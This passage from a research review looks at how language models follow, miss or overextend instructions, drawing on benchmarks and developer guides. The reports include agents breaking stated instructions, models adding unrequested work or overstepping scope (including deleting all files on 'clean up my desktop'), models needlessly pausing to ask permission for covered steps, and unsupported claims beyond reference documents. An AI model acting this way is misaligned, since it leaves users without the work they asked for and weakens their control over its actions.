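The ban on using a particular letter doesn't fit this pattern. It had nearly as many near misses as any other requirement, yet compliance hardly declined. Most violations came in the first fifth of the response, so models seem to break this rule almost immediately or not at all.

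Another 444 prompts each contained two requirements that no text could satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter e and including the word "telephone". Models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one requirement banned digits and another called for numbers, models obeyed the ban 91% of the time. So models don't generally favor bans over positive demands, or the reverse.

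A response can also pass a requirement without satisfying the writer. In 82% of the responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks, the model had left the blocks empty.

### Agents that do the job but break an instruction

Instructions for agents often cover both how to do a job and what the result should be. *MultiVerse*, published in November 2026, tests both in a simulation of 35 real services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. It runs 12 models in five harnesses each, where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the model's input. Each pairing of model and harness attempts 396 tasks three times, for a total of 71,280 attempts.

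About half the tasks come with extra instructions, typically three, such as looking up a customer's contact details before changing any of the customer's records. The benchmark checks these separately from the outcome:

- A script and a language model inspect the final state of the services.
- On tasks with a reference answer, a language model also checks the agent's closing message.
- A language model compares the record of what the agent did with each instruction.

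An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, succeeded 70.0% of the time, averaged over tasks with and without extra instructions. The best openly available model, Kimi K3, reached 52.4%.

On the tasks with extra instructions, 30.6% of failures came only from a broken instruction. That figure excludes some similar cases. In one task, the agent had to find an album on the user's phone and send its link to a group planning a party. The message had to be a two-item numbered list with the link at the very end, and the agent then had to confirm completion in a single sentence, without summarizing what it had done. GLM 5.2 sent the right group a message that met every requirement, but then told the user how it had found the album and where it had sent the link. That summary broke an instruction, but it also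 failed the check on the closing message, so the attempt isn't part of the 30.6%. The share rises to about 42% if it includes every failed attempt that left the services in the right state but broke an instruction.

Agents most often broke three kinds of instruction:

- **What to say and how to format it**, as in the album task.
- **When to ask for clarification** and when to proceed without asking.
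- **How to carry out the work**, for example without repeating a tool call whose result the agent already knows.

The last rate is based on only 16 checks, compared with 214 for the first. Models also differed in their weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1% of the requirements about clarification, while GLM 5.2, the most compliant model on working procedures, still broke 10.0% of the requirements about them.

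These rates don't estimate how often agents break instructions in everyday use. For each task, an annotator started with a job that a randomly chosen reference model could do, then added instructions until that model failed. The three reference models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the tasks may overrepresent what those models found difficult. The automatic judge was also sometimes too strict. A review of 90 recorded violations found that 11 were acceptable, in some cases because the instruction didn't apply.

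### How much trying again helps

If a model's failures were mostly random, a few more attempts would fix most of them. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Retrying a prompt helps much less than it would if the attempts were independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, three models got five attempts at each prompt. This raised the share of prompts with a perfect response by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent attempts should have raised it by more than 50. The five responses nearly always differed, but the models kept failing the same prompts.

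*MultiVerse* shows something similar. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 69% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance of success, it would solve 97% of tasks at least once in three runs and 32% all three times. It actually solved 77% at least once and 60% all three times, so it solved some tasks reliably and hardly ever solved others.

Asking models to write a plan first did not consistently change how many requirements they could handle. Asking them to check and revise their response raised the share of perfect responses by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

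### Formatting requirements next to another task

A single requirement can also suffer when the model has other work to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 prompts from IFEval, each of which sets a task and a formatting requirement, such as an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to the end of each prompt and checked whether the response still met the requirement. These are some of the results, in percent:

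| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| One trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| One math problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three math problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five math problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| A news article to summarize | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal gives the overall drop as 2% to 21%, though the drops in the detailed results run from about 1 to 20 points.

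Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of the response. Adding one math problem reduced DeepSeek's success at ending on an exact phrase by 50 points, and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Each type of requirement had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

Mittal interprets this as forgetting, by analogy with a person who means to post a letter on the way home and walks past the mailbox. A simpler possibility is that the model takes the requirement to apply only to the essay. Suppose a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase, then says "Additionally, please also complete the following" and gives a math problem. A model might end the essay with the phrase and then solve the problem. The checker would count that as a failure because the phrase is no longer at the end of the response,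 but many people would read the instruction as the model did. The same goes for a response that puts the essay in capitals and the math in ordinary type.

In the most encouraging result, compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal put the requirement under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a reminder. But the new prompt also dropped the original writing task, leaving only one task for the requirement to apply to. The improvement could therefore come from the heading, the reminder, the lighter workload or the clearer scope.

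A smaller experiment isolates the reminder better. Mittal combined up to five formatting requirements with up to three math problems, and tested every combination with and without the reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that met all the requirements by only 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. For o4-mini, the effect ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss across combinations, but this spread is mostly noise because each combination had only ten prompts. The reminder may still be worth adding, since it is only one sentence, but it probably didn't cause most of the recovery.

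### Requirements that make the task harder

Adding a formatting requirement can also lower accuracy on the task itself. In Mittal's experiment, adding one to a single math problem lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points. Mittal also reports a larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% on one problem without a requirement to 27% on three problems with a requirement. The extra problems can't fully explain that drop, because the same model scored 54% with five problems.

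Qi and colleagues, who took their requirements from a model's own correct solutions, provide better evidence. In one test, eight models had to use between 1 and 16 particular words in their solutions to math problems. On average, they included over 94% of the words but solved only 84% of the problems, a drop in accuracy that a benchmark checking only for the words would have missed. Most of the drop came with the first five required words.

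Even one requirement could do harm, especially in programming. Qi and colleagues tested the smaller models in their study with one type of requirement at a time and measured the share of earlier successes that they kept, in percent:

| Requirement | Mathematics | Questions that combine several facts | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 87.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Keywords | 89.0 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
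| Style | 89.6 | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| Method | 90.4 | 74.9 | 86.9 |
| Structure | 90.3 | 77.4 | 87.4 |

The requirements that Qi and colleagues call self-evident are so only in hindsight. A solution that happens to be 112 words long took no effort to keep to that length, but a model told to write 112 words must control the length while it works out the answer, and it doesn't know that its first solution would have met the requirement.

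In some of the 50 failures that Qi and colleagues read, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right answer but left out something like a unit, or code for an unusual input. So part of the measured loss comes from how models present their answers.

### Competition, position or conflict?

The results on math problems fit the idea that a task and its requirements compete for a limited resource inside the model. Qi and colleagues looked for this competition in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the next token. Failed responses gave more attention to the requirements than successful ones did, and the gap grew toward the end. Too much focus on the requirements may have disrupted the reasoning, but the correlation could also arise if models attend more to the requirements after they have already gone wrong.

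Mittal suggests the reverse for forgotten formatting, that the task crowds out the requirement, but didn't examine the models' internals. DeepSeek also met more of the requirements with three math problems than with one, which is hard to explain if each problem adds to the load. Some apparent competition comes from too little room for output. With a larger output limit and no other help, the number of requirements DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle at least half the time rose from two to four.

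A requirement's place in the prompt seems to matter little to whether a model follows it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports almost no correlation between a requirement's place in the list and whether the model met it. When Qi and colleagues moved the requirements from after the problem to before it, most of the six models they tested did about as well.

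The evidence that requirements at the end of a response are easily dropped comes mainly from Mittal's experiment, where they were also the easiest to misread. The evidence that models tend to keep following simple bans is stronger because it comes from both studies, but they explain it in nearly opposite ways. Mittal argues that models keep following a ban on commas because every new token is a chance to apply it. The other study argues that requirements fail when they need continuous attention. The two views may be compatible. A model can obey a ban on commas by looking only at the next token, but to write exactly five sentences it has to know how many it has already written. The ban on repeating any pair of adjacent words is an exception, because it depends on everything written so far, yet models still followed it well in long lists.

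The third explanation is that requirements conflict with one another. A detailed explanation in under 200 words is possible, but each demand makes the other harder to meet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, measure this by having a model answer the same prompt 11 times:

interference of A with B = (average score on B − average score on B when A is met) ÷ average score on B

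If responses score 0.8 for detail on average but only 0.4 when they stay under 200 words, the interference is 0.5. When interference exceeds 0.3, the model writes an extra instruction to reconcile the two demands, such as using bullet points for the key details. Across three benchmarks, these extra instructions reduced violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompts.

This is weaker evidence for the conflict explanation than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues also add instructions linking requirements that have little effect on each other. Some of the benefit may come from repeating a neglected requirement. Eleven responses is also a small sample for estimating interference, particularly if only two or three meet requirement A.

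However, in the study of 36 requirement types, only one of the 601 pairs had a clearly negative correlation, the pattern expected if meeting one requirement made the other harder to meet. But that study excluded combinations that no text could satisfy and tested only requirements that a script can check. It included no demands for both detail and brevity in the same response. Conflict may therefore explain many failures in ordinary requests but very few in a list of unrelated formatting rules.

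## What do models do with what an instruction leaves unsaid?

Suppose someone gives an assistant a ten-page report and asks it to make the heading on page one bold. The person doesn't mention the nine other headings. The assistant could guess that they should all match and make all ten bold, change only the first, or ask. Any of these might be right, because one person may have meant the first heading as an example and another may have wanted it to stand out.

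A label missing from a list is also a gap, but the benchmark's reference answer shows how to fill it. Most gaps have no reference answer, so researchers who study them must first decide what a writer would probably have wanted.

### Guessing what the writer wants

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed others by listing ways the task could go wrong or by examining mistakes that smaller models had made. Three people then reviewed the requirements, and each one stayed on the list if at least one of them considered it important.

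Each prompt stated only 10 of a task's 20 requirements. Yang and colleagues rotated the list so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let them compare results for the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. A script or a language model checked the answers, and the language model's judgments matched those of human checkers 95.6% of the time.

The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. When the prompt left a requirement out, their accuracy on it fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Even so, in 41.1% of cases a model met the unstated requirement in more than 98% of its answers. The rate was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as putting a summary at the top, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather.

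Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt omitted them. Much of that text may therefore be redundant. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models.

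A model can meet an unstated requirement without working out anything about the writer, although Yang and colleagues say that models "guess" such requirements. If a model opens every explanation with a summary, it will please writers who wanted one but didn't say so, and annoy those who would rather not have one. Yang and colleagues suspect that developers build the common formatting habits into models during training.

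According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model tends to give web pages and slides a cream background, serif type and a terracotta accent unless the user specifies a design. This style suits a hotel but not a financial dashboard, and the model may use it for both. Telling the model to avoid cream tends to make it switch to another fixed palette.

A model's default behavior can also change when its developer updates it. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Across updates, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable output. The comparison may understate how fragile performance on unstated requirements is, because accuracy can't fall far on a requirement the model rarely met before the update.

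Writing down every requirement doesn't solve the problem, since accuracy could fall by 19% as prompts stated more of them. Yang and colleagues instead built tools that choose which requirements to state, or how to word them. These raised accuracy by 4.8% on average, and the tool that chooses requirements could also shorten prompts by 43%. But a prompt that omits what the current model does by default relies on behavior that an update can change. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the model meets the requirements they leave out, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

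### Working out the intended task from examples

To separate inference from habit, an experiment needs writers who want different things and clues to what each one wants. Tamkin and colleagues built something like this in 2022, using sentences whose label may depend on either of two features. The choice of feature is random, so no habit can be right for every writer.

In one of their experiments, the only clues were labeled examples, from none up to twenty. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of ruling one of them out. The chance that the task is still ambiguous after n examples is then:

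chance of ambiguity = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

After five examples it is about 6%. Every model did considerably worse than an ideal reasoner, which would answer perfectly as soon as the examples ruled out one feature. But OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model with human-feedback training, did better than the human participants. Neither size nor feedback training alone was enough. Among OpenAI's mid-sized models, the feedback-trained version did worse than the ordinary one.

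Tamkin and colleagues also taught this skill to ordinary language models. After training on a small number of prompts whose early examples fitted two tasks, the models became much better at identifying the intended task in new cases. Training on unambiguous prompts didn't have this effect. Ordinary training data may therefore do little to teach models to infer a writer's intention, because most of it has only one possible reading. These results may not extend to everyday instructions, because the experiments used toy tasks with two possible readings, and the person who wants a bold heading hasn't given the model twenty examples to learn from.

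### Filling gaps in reference material

Many assistants answer from a company's documents, which may cover only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how assistants handle the parts the documents don't cover. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. The documents might cover only the first two.

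There were 30 such cases, each run five times with two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The basic prompt said only that the model was an advisory assistant and that the documents were its reference material. A second version added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part of each answer, including its own, and Mohammadi repeated the scoring with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are the shares of uncovered parts, in percent, on which the model made an unsupported claim:

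| Model | Haiku as judge: basic prompt | Haiku as judge: with instruction | Sonnet as judge: basic prompt | Sonnet as judge: with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71 | 0 | 85 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 6 | 93 | 9 |

Nothing in the basic prompt told the models to stay within the documents, so the high rates under that prompt don't show disobedience. A claim also counted as unsupported even if it was true, and some students would rather have a probable answer than none. Gaps in the documents also made unsupported conclusions easy to draw. One set said that a visa holder's family had the same healthcare rights as the visa holder but not what those rights were, so a reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for everyone.

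The pilot is small, and one person wrote both the cases and the scoring rules, but the effect of the instruction is far too large for those limits to explain. One general rule about gaps was enough, so the writer didn't have to predict each gap. The rule had a small drawback for Llama, which then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the documents did cover.

Even with the instruction, some answers contained subtler additions. Where the documents said most programs require a score of 6.5, an answer might give 6.5 as the required score. The stronger judge found an unsupported addition in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. These figures are rough, since Mohammadi's own labels matched that judge's on only 22 of 30 parts in a blind check.

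### Doing only what was written

Most of the evidence on literal reading comes from developers' guides, which describe how models tend to behave but rarely give figures. In a 2025 guide to its Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers they might have to ask explicitly for the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* warns that the model may follow instructions such as "be brief" more precisely than its predecessor did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* also describes the model as reading prompts literally and thoroughly.

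Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. Anthropic says it doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user didn't make, particularly at low effort settings, which limit how much work the model does. It would presumably make one heading bold and leave the other nine alone. Anthropic advises stating the scope, for example by saying that the formatting applies to every section.

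A literal reader can get a lower score by following more of its instructions. Suppose a company uses a model to review code, with a prompt that says "only report high-severity issues", and scores it by recall:

recall = real bugs reported ÷ all real bugs in the code

Anthropic warns that recall may fall when such a company switches to Opus 4.8, even though the model is better at finding bugs. Invented numbers show how. Imagine that the code contains 20 real bugs, 5 of them severe, and that the older model often ignores the limit:

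| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real bugs found | 12 | 16 |
| Severe bugs found | 4 | 5 |
| Real bugs reported | 10 | 5 |
| Recall, all bugs | 50% | 25% |
| Recall, severe bugs | 80% | 100% |

The newer model finds more bugs than the older one and reports exactly those the prompt asks for, but its recall is half as high because it follows a sentence in the prompt that the scorer ignores. In the early experiments on NIv2, by contrast, models scored well without using most of the definition.

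Anthropic calls this the likely explanation for a drop in recall but publishes no measurements, and a drop could also mean that a model had become worse at reviewing code. A company can check by asking both models to report every issue, with estimates of its severity and their confidence. If the newer model then has higher recall, the limit caused the drop. Anthropic recommends a prompt like this anyway, with filtering left to a separate step. If the model has to filter its own findings, the prompt should define the threshold concretely, since "important" leaves too much to interpretation.

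### Obeying a limit and still doing too much

Later Claude models can follow instructions literally and still do more than they were asked. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 may also take "only report high-severity issues" literally, but that it can widen a task by adding steps nobody requested or by applying its own idea of what the task should be. These tendencies are compatible because the limit on reporting is explicit, while an ordinary request to fix a bug doesn't forbid tidying the code around it.

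Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives the example of a model that drafts an email when the user hasn't asked for one. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 can do either too much or too little. When a user asks for a new feature, it sometimes repairs nearby code or adds more test files than the change needs. On long jobs, it sometimes stops to ask permission for a step that the request already covered.

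To prevent the extra work, Anthropic suggests instructing the model to report other problems at the end without fixing them. If the request is ambiguous, the model should choose the reading that the wording and surrounding code best support, state that assumption, and not build for other readings. In the report example, the model would make one heading bold and mention that the other nine are still plain. Anthropic says the instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions with no measurable change in task success. A benchmark that measured only task success would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

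The newest models still need this kind of guidance. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists approvals and "caution that builds up" among the topics in its guide to Claude Fable 5.2. The topics it lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5 include initiative and scope.

### When a model should ask

When a model asks a question, it avoids a wrong guess but delays the work. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a file the model has read can also make it pause. The guide includes sample prompts that push the model to act.

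GPT-6 Astra rarely broke a requirement about clarification in *MultiVerse*, which fits OpenAI's description. Agents in general still often fail to ask. In 29.5% of multi-turn attempts in *MultiVerse*, the agent never consulted the user, although that rate alone doesn't show how many of those attempts failed because the agent didn't ask.

Counting questions can't show whether a model asks well, because some questions are a waste of time. A simple rule is to ask when:

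chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If the assistant has a 30% chance of guessing wrong about the headings, and the user needs 10 seconds to undo the change, guessing wastes 3 seconds on average. That is less time than it takes to read and answer a question. If there is instead a 5% chance that the assistant deletes files that took 40 hours to make, the average loss is 2 hours, so it should ask, even though its guess is much more likely to be right.

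The sample prompt for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's guide tells the model to ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. Anthropic's guide has a similar prompt for Opus 5, which tells the model to check in only if different readings would lead to materially different work. To apply either rule, a model first has to notice that there is a second reading. If it never considers that the other headings might matter, it has no reason to ask about them.

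Stopping to ask a question delays work more when no one is there to answer. If an agent running overnight stops at midnight to ask something, it may lose eight hours. For such jobs, Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 that the user isn't watching and can't answer, and says that this sentence accounts for much of the prompt's effect. It also warns that the prompt may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who wants fewer needless requests for permission may also lose some useful questions.

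Better timing reduces the conflict. Both companies suggest that the model first do all the work that doesn't depend on the answer, then ask the user the question when it delivers the result. A user can also ask for questions before work begins. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* suggests having the model interview the user, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the design.

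A polite request can be ambiguous. If a user writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, according to Anthropic, although the user may have wanted it to make the changes. In its prompt for GPT-6, OpenAI tells the model to treat "can you..." as an instruction to do the work. Anthropic offers developers two opposite prompts. When the intent is unclear, one makes Claude act and the other makes it give recommendations instead. The same request may therefore lead to different actions in two products that run the same model.

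### What developers want their models to do

Besides guides to how their models behave, both companies publish documents about how the models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI classes this as pursuing the wrong goal, along with obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website. It says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

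OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents have to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. It also says that when instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. That phrase rules out a reading that satisfies the words but defeats their purpose. It doesn't settle what the model should do when an instruction's wording covers one heading but its purpose may extend to ten.

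*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company intends for Claude. In announcing the current version, Anthropic explained why it relies mostly on Claude's judgment and keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes cases. Rules make a model's behavior more predictable and easier to test, but a model may apply them badly in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Anthropic was discussing its own rules for Claude, but a user's instructions have the same weakness.

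### Literal or liberal reading

A model that reads instructions literally is easier to correct. If nine headings stay plain, the writer can see what the request left out and add it. This matters most to a company that runs one prompt on thousands of cases and needs to predict what the model will do with each. Anthropic likewise says that Opus 4.8's literal reading generally suits carefully tuned prompts and automated pipelines.

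But literal reading works poorly when the writer fails to foresee a requirement. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models most often missed conditional requirements, which are also easy for writers to forget. A travel company may not notice that it left visas out of its prompt until border officers turn a customer away.

A liberal reader might have mentioned the visa, but its mistakes can be harder to find. A user who asked for one bug fix may not check whether the model also changed how a neighboring function works. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi accepts that models have to follow the spirit of rules and implicit requests for the system to work well, but argues that this could have bad consequences as models become more capable. The commentary compares the problem to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots reason their way from rules about protecting people to actions that nobody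 ordered.

For everyday requests, the size and reversibility of a mistake probably matter more than either principle. A liberal reading is a reasonable default when the action is easy to undo and the model states its assumption, because the user can correct a wrong assumption in one reply. When the action is hard to undo, the model should do only what the user clearly authorized and ask about the rest.

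Writers can also make liberal reading safer by giving the reason for a request. Anthropic compares the bare order "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. A model that knows the reason can also avoid other unpronounceable symbols, which neither version mentions. Similarly, "make the first heading bold so that readers can tell it's the title" would settle whether to bold the other nine. Anthropic says that Fable 5 tends to perform better when it understands the purpose of a request, but gives no figures.
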